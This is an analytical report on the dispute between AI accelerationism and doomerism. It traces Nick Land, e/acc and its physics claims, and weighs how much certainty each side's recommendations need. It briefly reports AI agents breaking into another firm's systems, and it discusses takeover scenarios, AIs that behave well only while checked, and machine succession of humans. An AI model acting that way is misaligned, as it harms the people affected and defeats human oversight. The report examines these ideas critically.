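# Accelerationism and Doomerism: What Each Claims About AI and How Much Certainty Each Needs

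## What the two positions are and what it means to be committed to one

Accelerationism and doomerism are opposed views about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance. Accelerationists want it to advance as fast as possible. Doomers (the word comes mostly from their opponents) think AI far more capable than humans would probably lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Most of them want AI development to slow down or stop.

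In September 2026 the argument reached US national politics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide by NPR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into another firm's systems that summer, agreed, but President Trump refused, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. In November METR, a nonprofit research group, reported that, judging by test scores, AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would probably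 come in 2027. But Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so hardly anyone outside the company can check METR's finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that even most people who fear AI takeover expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months.

### The terms

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological change, or the capitalism that drives it. Its supporters give different reasons. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and borrowed ideas from the philosopher Nick Land, appeals to physics, evolution and markets. The group that NPR's journalists call the "tech right" wants much the same policy, but largely to keep the United States ahead of China.

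Doomerism is the view that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. So someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and wants strict regulation is not a doomer in this sense, although many people would call her one.

Both definitions rely on some other terms. *Superintelligence* is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all strategically relevant tasks, such as research, planning, persuasion and weapons design. A system could meet this definition and still be worse than humans at other tasks, such as writing poetry. Many people on both sides expect superintelligence to arrive through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves without human intervention. *The five most important debates in AI right now*, which Thompson and a co-author wrote in November 2026, lists whether this will happen in 2027 as one of the five. An *intelligence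 explosion* is the very rapid growth in capability that some people expect to follow.

In this report, *alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Other definitions are more demanding. Texas Public Radio, for example, defines it as making systems behave in a way that reflects human values and obeys safety rules. A system can meet the first definition but not the second if its developers are bad people. One that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned in the sense used here, but it would not make anyone else safer.

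An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Both would be catastrophes, but neither would be existential unless humanity never recovered from it.

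The last term is *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The expression seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum, and it spread widely in 2023. Different people's figures are hard to compare because they differ on the outcome and the period. Elon Musk has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, without specifying how bad or by when. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who once had "e/acc" in his profile, gives a p(doom) by 2050 of "literally zero". In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he also sees a 5 percent chance that people will have discarded every human body for a silicon substrate by then. Anyone who counts that outcome as extinction would have to put Narayanan's own figure at 5 percent or more.

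A p(doom) estimate can also be ambiguous about whether it assumes that superintelligence gets built. Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence, once built, would kill everyone with probability 0.9, but gives it only a 0.2 chance of existing by 2050. If it is the only route to doom, her p(doom) by 2050 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. She can honestly report 90 percent or 18 percent, depending on how she interprets the question.

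### Where the two words came from

"Accelerationism" began as a critic's word, and people who liked the idea later adopted it. Some peak-oil and climate pessimists called themselves "doomers", but in the later dispute over AI the word comes mostly from opponents.

Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationism" in a 1967 novel, but Benjamin Noys, a British critic of the idea, introduced it to political theory. This is usually dated to 2010, when Noys published *The Persistence of the Negative*. *Accelerated Times?*, a University of Chichester case study of his work, gives that date and says his target was 1970s philosophical positions that aimed to speed up market forces until capitalism fell into crisis. The university employs Noys and wrote the study to demonstrate his influence, so it has an interest in crediting him, but Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, also says that Noys first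 named the idea, and did so "in a critical vein". The 2010 date is slightly late, since Monoskop, an online reference site, lists a blog post by Noys titled "Accelerationism" from October 2008.

In 2013 two writers on the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, adopted the insult as the name of their programme and published a manifesto for an accelerationist politics. They wanted to use capitalist technology to get beyond capitalism. A decade later, e/acc supporters wanted capitalism to run faster and had no plans to get beyond it. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) judges that the right-wing strand has lasted best. He also notes that violent far-right extremists use "accelerationism" to mean hastening social conflict through attacks. This report does not use the word in that sense.

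By July 2006, before "doomer" was applied to AI, the word was current among people worried about peak oil, the point after which world oil production declines. *CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006), a post signed "Doctor Doom" on the sceptical blog Peak Oil Debunked, describes how a website convinced its writer that industrial civilisation would collapse and billions would die, and how he later talked himself out of it. He thought the argument contained errors, such as rejecting the alternatives to oil one at a time when they only had to suffice together. But the tone finally put him off. He called the doomer view a dogma and complained of its believers' smug certainty. Doomers were therefore being accused of false certainty by 2006, long before anyone made that charge against people worried about AI.

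People later applied the word to climate pessimism, and it reached a wider audience in 2019 through commentary on an essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who argued that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe. In early 2024, Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that some e/acc supporters in San Francisco described their cause simply as resistance to regulation and to AI "doomers".

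The older uses of the word carry a connotation of inevitability that fits the AI case poorly. Peak-oil doomers, as the ex-doomer described them, treated the end of modern life as inevitable, and some resigned themselves to it. Most of those who expect AI to kill everyone think that people can still prevent this by not building it. Shapira, for example, used the notes to his interview with Narayanan to advertise a march for an AI treaty, which suggests that he thinks the outcome can still be changed.

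### Why the labels are a poor guide

Journalists who tried to map the factions in September 2026 disagreed about who belongs where. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, lists Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies building the most advanced systems, as the leading doomer inside the industry. It also classes Eliezer Yudkowsky as a doomer. He is a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The report lists Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist, among the accelerationists because he dismisses warnings of existential danger as overblown. Someone could share that opinion about the risk without particularly wanting AI to develop faster.

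NPR's journalists group Yudkowsky with the effective altruists, whose movement began with global poverty and now spends much of its effort on threats to humanity's long-term future. By the journalists' own criterion, he fits better with the "safetyists". They say effective altruists generally fund safety work, while safetyists do the research and campaign in public, and Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute and has been campaigning for years. They also note that other factions use "AI Doomers" as a derisive name for effective altruists, regardless of how likely an individual altruist thinks doom is.

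The New York Times sorted executives by what they want to happen: slow down, speed up, or something in between. This works better than sorting them by state of mind, because recommendations are easier to observe, but the reporters still needed a category for people who had "shifted", and put Altman and Musk in it. Beliefs and recommendations need separate entries because of cases like Musk, who has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and also founded an AI company.

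Opponents use "doomer" most broadly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, describes two doomer camps, one that would halt the building of AI entirely and one that consists of companies like Anthropic. Readers can't tell what a person believes from a label that covers both Anthropic and the people who would shut it down. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) does distinguish AI safety from AI doom. Many people called doomers reject the label. On the other side, Narayanan decided that e/acc was not for him, though he remained as optimistic as anyone in it.

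### Belief, ideology and commitment

A view becomes an ideology when its factual claims, values and programme of action support one another, so a prediction alone is not an ideology. An e/acc supporter might believe that technology solves the problems that technology causes, value growth and the spread of intelligence, and conclude that governments should not regulate AI. A doomer might believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, value human survival above getting AI's benefits a few decades sooner, and conclude that governments should impose a moratorium, meaning an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI.

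Any worked-out politics has all three parts, and there is nothing wrong with that. The problem arises when people accept the factual claim because they already like the programme. The ex-doomer of 2006 accused "powerdowners" of doing this, since they said that an agrarian future was unavoidable and also wanted one.

In debates about AI, people often accept a position's prediction or its programme without accepting both. Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year, a forecast as dramatic as many doomers make, but he draws none of their conclusions. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but much of his case concerns oligarchs and working people, and a person could reach the doomer programme from those concerns without making the doomer prediction.

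That leaves the matter of how strongly someone has to believe a claim before a programme follows from it. An example with a river in it is easier than one with a superintelligence. A homeowner thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the river will flood her house this winter and do $20,000 of damage. Sandbags cost $200 and, let us suppose, would keep the water out. On a plain reckoning of expected costs she should lay them if the probability of a flood, times $20,000, exceeds $200, which is to say if the probability exceeds 1 percent. In general:

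threshold probability = cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

She could also sell the house now at a loss of $12,000, but that would make sense only if she thought the chance of a flood was at least 60 percent. So she lays the sandbags and stays, even though she believes there will be no flood. Her estimate of the chance of a flood is different from the probability needed to justify acting, which depends on the action.

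In this report, an *epistemic commitment* is a belief, held at a certain strength, without which a position's recommendation does not follow. A homeowner who lays sandbags against a flood is committed to believing that the risk is above 1 percent, and selling the house would commit her to believing it is above 60 percent. Her neighbour, who thinks sandbags are a waste of money, is committed to believing the risk is below 1 percent, because doing nothing is also a recommendation.

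The commitment depends on what is recommended, not on how confident the person recommending it is. The neighbour on the other side may be certain that a flood is coming and still recommend only sandbags. Sandbags make sense without that certainty, so refuting it would not refute his recommendation. The same distinction applies to the common charge that accelerationists and doomers both need confident beliefs about an uncertain future. It is easy to show that both groups include confident people, but this does not settle whether their recommendations require that confidence.

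There is a further complication, which is how well founded the 5 percent is. She may have a century of river records, or a remark from the postman. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is *epistemic uncertainty*, as opposed to the randomness of the weather itself. Say that all she can defend is a range from 2 to 10 percent. For the sandbags this makes no difference, since the whole range lies above 1 percent, and for selling it makes none either. But if the only barrier that worked cost $1,000, the threshold would be 5 percent, in the middle of her range, and she would have good reason to go and look for the records. (With AI there are no records of past superintelligences to look for, and the loss has no agreed price. Those are the two places where the analogy strains.)

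It is therefore worth asking anyone in this dispute what they predict, how firmly they believe it, what evidence they base it on, and what would change their mind.

Narayanan predicts that AI will not wipe out humanity by 2050, and he gives the contrary a probability of zero. His main argument is that markets will prevent any single system from taking control of the future, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. When Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than that summer's could make him take doom seriously, he replied that he already expected much crazier things and completely ruled out the death of all humans. This is a stronger commitment than optimism about AI requires. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a prior probability by some factor, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who had said one in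 a thousand could be just as optimistic and still revise that estimate as evidence came in.

Kokotajlo's forecast can be tested against evidence, but it matters how firmly one reads it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #194*, a newsletter issue of November 2026, warned readers not to treat such predictions as assurances, and complained that some people were already preparing to declare the whole field discredited if 2027 passed quietly. He is right that a missed date need not discredit a forecaster, but this defence is available only to those who stated a probability beforehand. If a forecaster gave an intelligence explosion in 2027 a 30 percent chance, a sceptic gave it 1 percent, and none happens, the forecaster had assigned 0.70 to the actual outcome and the sceptic 0.99. A reader who had trusted them equally should then favour the sceptic by about 1.4 to 1. Had the forecaster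 said 95 percent, the ratio would be about 20 to 1.

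## Accelerationist philosophy from Nick Land to e/acc

Nick Land, the English philosopher from whom e/acc borrowed some of its ideas, holds that capitalism and machine intelligence are one self-reinforcing process that humans cannot stop. He taught in the 1990s at the University of Warwick, where he and a colleague, Sadie Plant, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. The group mixed philosophy with rave music, science fiction and amphetamines. Admirers still quote a line from "Meltdown", a talk he gave in 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." According to *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), an article in The New Yorker, Land had a breakdown by 1998, left academia and resurfaced in Shanghai as a far-right writer who wanted computers to rule authoritarian city-states.

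### Land's runaway process

Land's argument starts from feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does by turning the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the noise builds to a howl. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes modern history as positive feedback between trade and industry. Trade pays for machines, machines make goods cheaper, cheaper goods widen trade, and wider trade pays for more machines. Land argues that as this loop strengthens, it depends less and less on what any person wants, and he calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master".

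Land took the idea from two French philosophers, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In 1972 they asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push it further, and they suggested that people should "accelerate the process". Karl Marx had made a similar suggestion in 1848, when he supported free trade because he thought it would hasten a workers' revolution. Land also favors acceleration, but not as a way to bring about a revolution. He thinks capitalism is always destroying its own earlier forms, so speeding it up is the same as destroying it.

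He thinks nobody can stop the process because deciding takes time, and the process leaves less and less time to decide. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law. If a technology doubles in power every year, it will be 8 times as powerful when the law passes. If the doubling time has fallen to four months, it will be 512 times as powerful, and the law will regulate a version of the technology that no longer matters.

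This is a fair worry about slow institutions, but they aren't necessarily helpless. A law that stopped the doubling would not go out of date in this way. Runaway processes also have limits. A fire burns out when its fuel is gone, and the howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its maximum volume. Land would need to show that humans would lose control before capitalism reached its limits, but he doesn't estimate where those limits are.

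Instead, Land settles the matter by definition, writing that anything that keeps feeding acceleration will "by essence" be capital. Under this definition, even the Apollo programme, which was planned and funded by taxes, was capital in so far as it sped things up. No event could then count as technology advancing without capitalism, so the claim gives no information about what to expect. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a reply to Land, makes a related complaint about positions that immunise themselves against reasons.

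Land looks less like a forecaster in Vincent Lê's reading. In *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in *Aeon*, Lê argues that Land's politics changed but always served to attack human narcissism, our habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around us. Around 1988 Land thought that revolt against capitalism would do this best. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better, because an artificial superintelligence would show how limited and accidental our intelligence is. Lê calls Land's original view a philosophy of human extinction, and concludes that the far-right terrorists who call themselves accelerationists and the technologists of e/acc both get it wrong, since each group hopes that some humans will fare well.

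Lê's reading changes how much Land has to believe. To puncture human vanity, it is enough that superintelligence is possible. "Nothing human makes it out" requires it to be close to certain, and to be fatal. Land still talks as if he means the stronger claim. At a party in San Francisco that The New Yorker's reporter attended, the musician Grimes told him that she felt an urge to make it all stop. He replied that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". (Earlier the same evening he had said that the world was "muddling through".)

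### Hyperstition

Land and his Warwick group used *hyperstition* to mean a belief that helps make itself true. A bank run is an ordinary example. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails.

In 1993 Land described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that was assembling itself out of human resources. Read literally, this requires an effect to come before its cause. Read as hyperstition, it requires only that people expect superintelligence and therefore invest in it, study it and try to build it first. The idea of a future machine then affects the present through their plans, which seems true of AI to some degree.

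Guillaume Verdon, who started e/acc, uses the same idea for a different purpose. Around the beginning of 2022, he noticed a lot of pessimism about technology. In a December 2023 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls this "doom mindset" hyperstitious, by which he means that expecting a worse future makes one more likely. He felt a responsibility to spread optimism instead.

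Whether optimism helps make itself true depends on the outcome. It can help a company get founded, since founding one takes money and effort that pessimists would withhold. But believing that a bridge is safe does not make it safe, and may lead people to skip the inspection. So optimism about what AI will be able to do probably helps make itself true, while optimism about its safety could make AI less safe. A warning can also do good by preventing the disaster it predicts, if people heed it and take precautions.

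### The left-wing version

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who took up the accelerationist label in 2013, agreed with Land that capitalism had developed technology further than any earlier system, but denied that it would continue to do so. Their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* complains of patent wars and of an economy that produces slightly better gadgets instead of space travel. It also says that work has spread into the rest of life, although the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would come to work three hours a day.

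Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argue that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism moves fast, but only within the limits of what is profitable, whereas the acceleration they want includes choosing a direction. They would keep the existing networks of production, finance and logistics but use them for common ends. They also want less work for everyone and economic planning that uses large data sets and computer models.

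They want technology because they think the left needs it to win social conflicts, but they also write, "Never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us." Their programme requires them to believe that a political movement could take over the most advanced technology and plan well with it. Their evidence for this is thin because they have no example that worked. Their model is Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to manage an economy by computer, and they concede that both it and the Soviet experiments of the 1950s and 1960s were unsuccessful. They blame the political and technological constraints of the time, and they may be right.

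Land replied in 2017 that left accelerationism depended on an artificial distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration. According to Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment*, he thinks capitalism has consumed every attempt to direct acceleration beyond it. His prediction that left accelerationism would gain no serious momentum has held up, since by Noys's account the movement has faded most on the left. But that political failure doesn't show that the distinction is artificial. The Apollo programme suggests that states can direct a particular technology towards goals they choose. Land's view doesn't allow for this, although Srnicek and Williams hoped for more.

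### The e/acc argument in steps

Verdon is a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google, and Fortune (2023) describes him as one of e/acc's leaders. He launched the movement under the name Beff Jezos. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a tweet introduced the movement in May 2022. Its main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared two months later. Verdon calls the text "quickly put together". It credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

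1. *Dissipative adaptation.* Matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and convert it to entropy (roughly, the degree to which energy has spread out and become useless). Futures that contain such matter are exponentially more probable.
2. *Evolution.* Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so the universe favours good replicators. Natural selection is a special case of this.
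3. *Intelligence.* Organisms that recognise patterns find resources sooner. Past a certain scale, intelligence becomes conscious.
4. *Capitalism as intelligence.* Companies and states are organisms made of people. Competition moves resources to those that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. *Variance against control.* A population with more variety adapts faster. Central control suppresses variety, and no controller can predict a chaotic system.
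6. *The "will of the universe".* People should help this process along instead of slowing it down.
7. *No allegiance to biology.* To spread to the stars, intelligence will have to move out of biological bodies, and e/acc has no objection.

The argument moves quickly from physics to a policy and then to the end of the human body. The early steps are meant to support the later ones, so the argument depends mostly on the physics.

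### What England's physics supports

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who developed the theory of dissipative adaptation at MIT. He started from a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999 about processes in contact with a *heat bath*, meaning surroundings at a steady temperature. In simplified form:

probability of the process ÷ probability of the same process in reverse = e^(entropy produced)

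When a billiard ball with 2 joules of energy rolls to a stop at room temperature, friction produces about 5 × 10^20 units of entropy (with Boltzmann's constant set to 1). For the ball to start moving again, the atoms of the cloth would have to return all that energy in a coordinated way. This is less probable than the original roll by a factor of e^(5 × 10^20), which is why nobody has seen it.

England used this relation to compare two states that a system might end up in. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique on LessWrong, goes through his derivation and finds no mistake in it that matters. But four quantities decide which state is more probable, and e/acc uses only one of them:

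- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium (closer is more probable);
- how easily the path to it could run backwards (easier is more probable, because complicated paths are hard to travel in either direction);
- how much work the system dissipates on the way, on average (more is more probable);
- how consistent that dissipation is from one path to another (steadier is more probable).

On a logarithmic scale these four factors add up, so the other three can outweigh dissipation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a living state scores 20 higher than a dead one on dissipation but 50 lower on the other three combined. Its total is 30 lower, so the dead state is more probable by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. England's result is that more dissipation makes a state more probable *if everything else is equal*, a condition Verdon leaves out.

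The equation also applies only where there is a heat bath and an outside source of work that drives the system. The Earth meets these conditions because the Sun heats it and it radiates into cold space, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. Verdon's conclusion is about what the universe favours, so England's result cannot establish it.

Even on Earth, the dissipation term does not distinguish living things from nonliving ones. Sunlight turns into heat at about the same rate whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, although the tree converts some of it into sugar first. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. Explaining why the two planets differ requires studying chemistry and temperature, as biologists already did.

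Life would be a poor way to produce entropy if that were the goal. Supermassive black holes account for about 25 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars. According to the critique, throwing a given mass of food into any realistic black hole formed from a star produces more entropy than letting a colony of bacteria grow on it, however long the bacteria breed. The writer, an amateur in this field, says some of the critique could be wrong. But the objections about missing terms and assumptions don't depend on the cosmic estimates, and anyone who knows basic statistical mechanics can check those objections against England's paper.

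England himself wrote in a 2015 article, which a commenter quotes beneath *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that dissipative adaptation should by then seem "too simple an idea to be true", and that the reality was more complicated even in principle. In particular, he noted that rare paths with unusually low dissipation can upset the averages. He wrote this seven years before e/acc existed, so he was qualifying his own theory, not judging Verdon's use of it.

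Accelerationism is a view about speed, which the second law of thermodynamics does not determine. Under that law, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, which gives a direction of change but no rate. Hydrogen and oxygen would raise total entropy by turning into water, but a mixture of them can sit in a bottle for years because the reaction needs a spark to start. Diamond turns into graphite at room temperature, but too slowly to notice. Some physicists have proposed a separate principle that driven systems tend to produce entropy as fast as they can, but it is disputed and does not follow from the second law. Verdon told the podcast that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that life is a better way of producing it. Even if he were right about the end state, physics would give no reason to reach it by 2030 instead of 2300.

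### Evolution, minds and markets

The step to evolution holds even without Jeremy England's physics, because Darwin's theory of natural selection doesn't depend on it. If some things copy themselves, pass on their traits and differ in how many copies they leave, the ones that leave more copies become more common.

But selection doesn't generally favor intelligence. Bacteria have been very successful without any. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts but lost their own, because a worm living in another animal's intestine doesn't need one. Intelligence spreads only in environments where its advantages outweigh its disadvantages.

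The argument is weaker still for consciousness. Verdon says there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligent systems that feel nothing, because they would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones, but he gives no mechanism. Selection acts on what a system does, so it would favour consciousness only if consciousness affected behaviour in a way that unconscious processing couldn't match. Nobody knows whether it does, and the future Verdon recommends depends on the answer, because no one would be there to enjoy a galaxy full of efficient machines that felt nothing.

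The claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence is partly right. When a frost kills the coffee crop, the price rises, and people who have never heard of the frost drink less coffee. Prices reflect information that no single planner has. Verdon, however, writes of markets capturing "utility/energy" as though these were one thing. A market can be very good at solving problems and still solve the wrong ones, because it responds to what people will pay for. It gives little weight to someone with no money and, unless a law protects them, none to the fish in a river downstream of a factory.

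Verdon thinks that competition will also select for safe AI. He told the podcast's host, Lex Fridman, that customers won't buy unreliable systems and that a company that deploys a harmful system should be liable for it. Fridman raised an argument by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but thinks the process favours AIs over humans and could end in human extinction. Verdon replied that humans turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that suited them, and that buyers are now doing the same with AI.

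The comparison with dog breeding supports his case as long as humans do the choosing. Breeders could see how a dog behaved, they decided which dogs bred, and they were smarter than the dogs. Buyers can likewise reject an AI system that gives bad answers, but they can't easily reject one that behaves well only while someone is checking. If AI systems end up doing most of the buying, human preferences will shape the selection much less. Hendrycks's argument is about that later stage, where the comparison doesn't apply.

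### Fisher's theorem and central control

In the notes, Verdon argues for variety using Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his version, the rate at which average fitness changes in any collection of organisms is proportional to the variance in fitness. The biologist Ronald Fisher made the narrower claim that the increase in mean fitness *due to natural selection* equals the *additive genetic* variance in fitness. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes and that offspring reliably inherit.

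A small example shows why the qualifications matter. Half the members of a population leave one offspring each, the other half leave three, and offspring inherit their parents' type exactly. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, a quarter are of the one-offspring type and three quarters are of the three-offspring type, so mean fitness is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. The gain of 0.5 equals the variance divided by the mean (1 ÷ 2), as the discrete version of the theorem requires.

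Fisher's theorem does not guarantee that a varied population gets fitter overall. If the differences were luck and nobody inherits them, the variance is still 1, but the gain is zero. If they are inherited but crowding leaves everyone with one fewer offspring, the mean becomes 1.5, which is lower than at the start, even though selection produced the full gain given by the theorem.

Something like the theorem holds for markets. If each firm keeps its own steady growth rate, the faster growers take up a larger share of the economy, and average growth (weighted by size) rises at a rate equal to the variance of growth rates. But this works only if firms that grew quickly last year tend to do so again. The result also doesn't measure welfare, since a firm that grows by dumping waste in a river can raise the average as much as one that grows by curing a disease.

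The case for variety also assumes that failures stay local, and for AI this assumption matters most. Ten restaurants can try ten menus, the bad ones close, and the town eats better. But if one menu could poison the whole town, more experiments would mean more danger. Suppose each AI developer independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster from which nobody recovers. With 10 developers, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent, and with 100 it is about 63 percent.

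Verdon's own analogy has the same gap. He explained to Fridman that engineers spread information across many parts of a quantum computer so that damage to one part does not destroy it, and argued that power over AI should be spread out in the same way. This is a good reason to fear a system that a few corrupt people at the top can ruin, and he is right that a single AI monopoly would be dangerous, since no rival could check it. But spreading power out protects only against local faults, not against faults that travel from one part to another.

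His remaining argument is that control must fail because society is chaotic, so small forecasting errors grow exponentially, and because regulators work with crude models. This may well rule out detailed central planning, but not every kind of control, because control often works without a forecast. A thermostat, Land's own example of how negative feedback holds a system in place, measures the room's temperature and corrects it without a model of the weather. Rules that respond to measured harms can work the same way, if someone can measure the harm before it is too large to correct.

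Verdon also cites chaos as his reason for not giving a p(doom). He told Fridman that the system is "far too chaotic" for anyone to estimate the likelihood of particular futures accurately, and that people who claim to do so would be very rich from trading stocks. Yet he also said that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically". He reconciles the two claims by calling physics the only prior we have. If England's equation doesn't support that prior, his reasons for refusing to forecast disaster apply equally to forecasts of growth.

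### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were sound and the universe did tend towards larger and cleverer civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what does happen can't establish what ought to happen without a value judgement. A reader of Verdon's notes illustrated this in the comments with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed the soil.

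Some e/acc supporters reply that values also evolve, and that the ones that make their holders grow will survive. This might predict which values people will have in a thousand years, but it gives nobody today a reason to adopt them. Slavery was wrong throughout the thousands of years it survived in many prosperous societies.

Verdon comes close to giving a better answer in the podcast. He says consciousness is precious, so we have a responsibility to spread it in order to preserve it, because the options are "to grow or die". Adding this value closes the logical gap, but the moral argument no longer relies on physics. It now depends on an ordinary factual claim, that going faster makes consciousness more likely to survive. Doomers also value consciousness, but they believe going faster makes its survival less likely.

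Verdon's appeal to inevitability also makes it hard to explain why anyone should campaign for acceleration. If physics guarantees acceleration, people can't slow it down and the campaign is unnecessary. E/acc supporters can respond in two ways.

One option is to treat the trend as likely but not certain, and to count human effort among the reasons it is likely. Someone can predict a harvest partly because farmers will sow, and still urge them to sow. But then a slowdown is also possible, and "you can't fight the universe" is no longer an argument against it.

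The other is to say that the process will continue anyway, and that people can choose only whether to join it. Verdon described the choice to Fridman as joining the acceleration or going "back in the forest". This makes sense as advice if the process carries along those who join it. Land doubts that it will. He expects the process to discard its hosts, including its supporters, and wrote in 2017 that accelerationism in its colder variants "tends to laugh". This expectation is why his writing contains so little practical advice.

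### Being succeeded by machines

In his 2022 notes, Verdon was open about replacing the human body. He wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", in contrast to transhumanism, which aims to improve humans with technology and which he finds too human-centred. He thinks people will eventually see that focus on humans as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. By the end of 2023 he sounded milder, telling Fridman that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological machines. The investor Marc Andreessen, who adopted the e/acc label, is more reassuring still, saying that the machines work for us.

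Critics of e/acc often conflate the claims that a mind could exist in silicon, that it would be fine if people gradually chose to become such minds, and, much worse, that it would be fine if such minds killed everybody. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on LessWrong, a defender complains that opponents accuse e/acc supporters of accepting murderous AI merely because they think minds can run on machines. The defender is right that this doesn't follow. Someone may think an adopted child is as good as a biological one and still care what happens to the biological one. The defender also reports that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone.

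Still, indifference to biology removes a safeguard, because someone who doesn't care whether humans continue can't object to a takeover on that ground. If she cares only about the total amount of intelligence or consciousness, she has to ask what the successors are like, and she has no objection left if they seem impressive enough. Verdon argues that if earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks", we would not exist. That explains why we are glad our ancestors gave way, but it doesn't give the ancestors a reason to have wanted it, and most species that ever lived left no descendants.

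### E/acc as a change of mood

Many of e/acc's sympathizers treat it as a cultural corrective rather than a proof. The New Atlantis called accelerationism an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presents e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to the degrowth and doomer movements. Verdon has called it an optimism virus, and his talk of hyperstition fits this reading, since a slogan can encourage people to build things without being true. Xenogothic, who writes about the older accelerationism, is less sympathetic, however, and *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as a rebranding of free-market optimism for the age of AI.

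The cultural reading answers the objections from physics, because if the thermodynamics is a creation story for engineers, there is little point in checking its equations. But a corrective to gloom supports much weaker conclusions than those in the notes. If people in technology had become too pessimistic, it would follow that they should be more optimistic, and perhaps build more power stations and approve more medicines. It would not follow that AI in particular should advance as fast as possible, because one of their fears could be well founded even if they were too pessimistic overall.

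Verdon's views on concentrated power also don't depend on his physics, so a person could share them without believing that the universe has a goal. He told Fridman that an alliance between the largest AI companies and the government could become a cartel with "absolute power over the people", and he wants open-source systems to stay close behind the leaders so that no one company can dominate the market.

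### What a believer must hold

With the physics gone, three beliefs carry the argument. Not every supporter needs all of them.

Anyone who would accept machines as humanity's successors has to believe that the process favours *minds worth having*, meaning minds that are conscious and whose lives go well. Such a person also has to be very sure of this, because nobody could reverse the handover. Someone who is two-thirds confident that the successors would feel anything is accepting a one-in-three chance of a universe without consciousness. At present, no test for consciousness in machines could raise that confidence.

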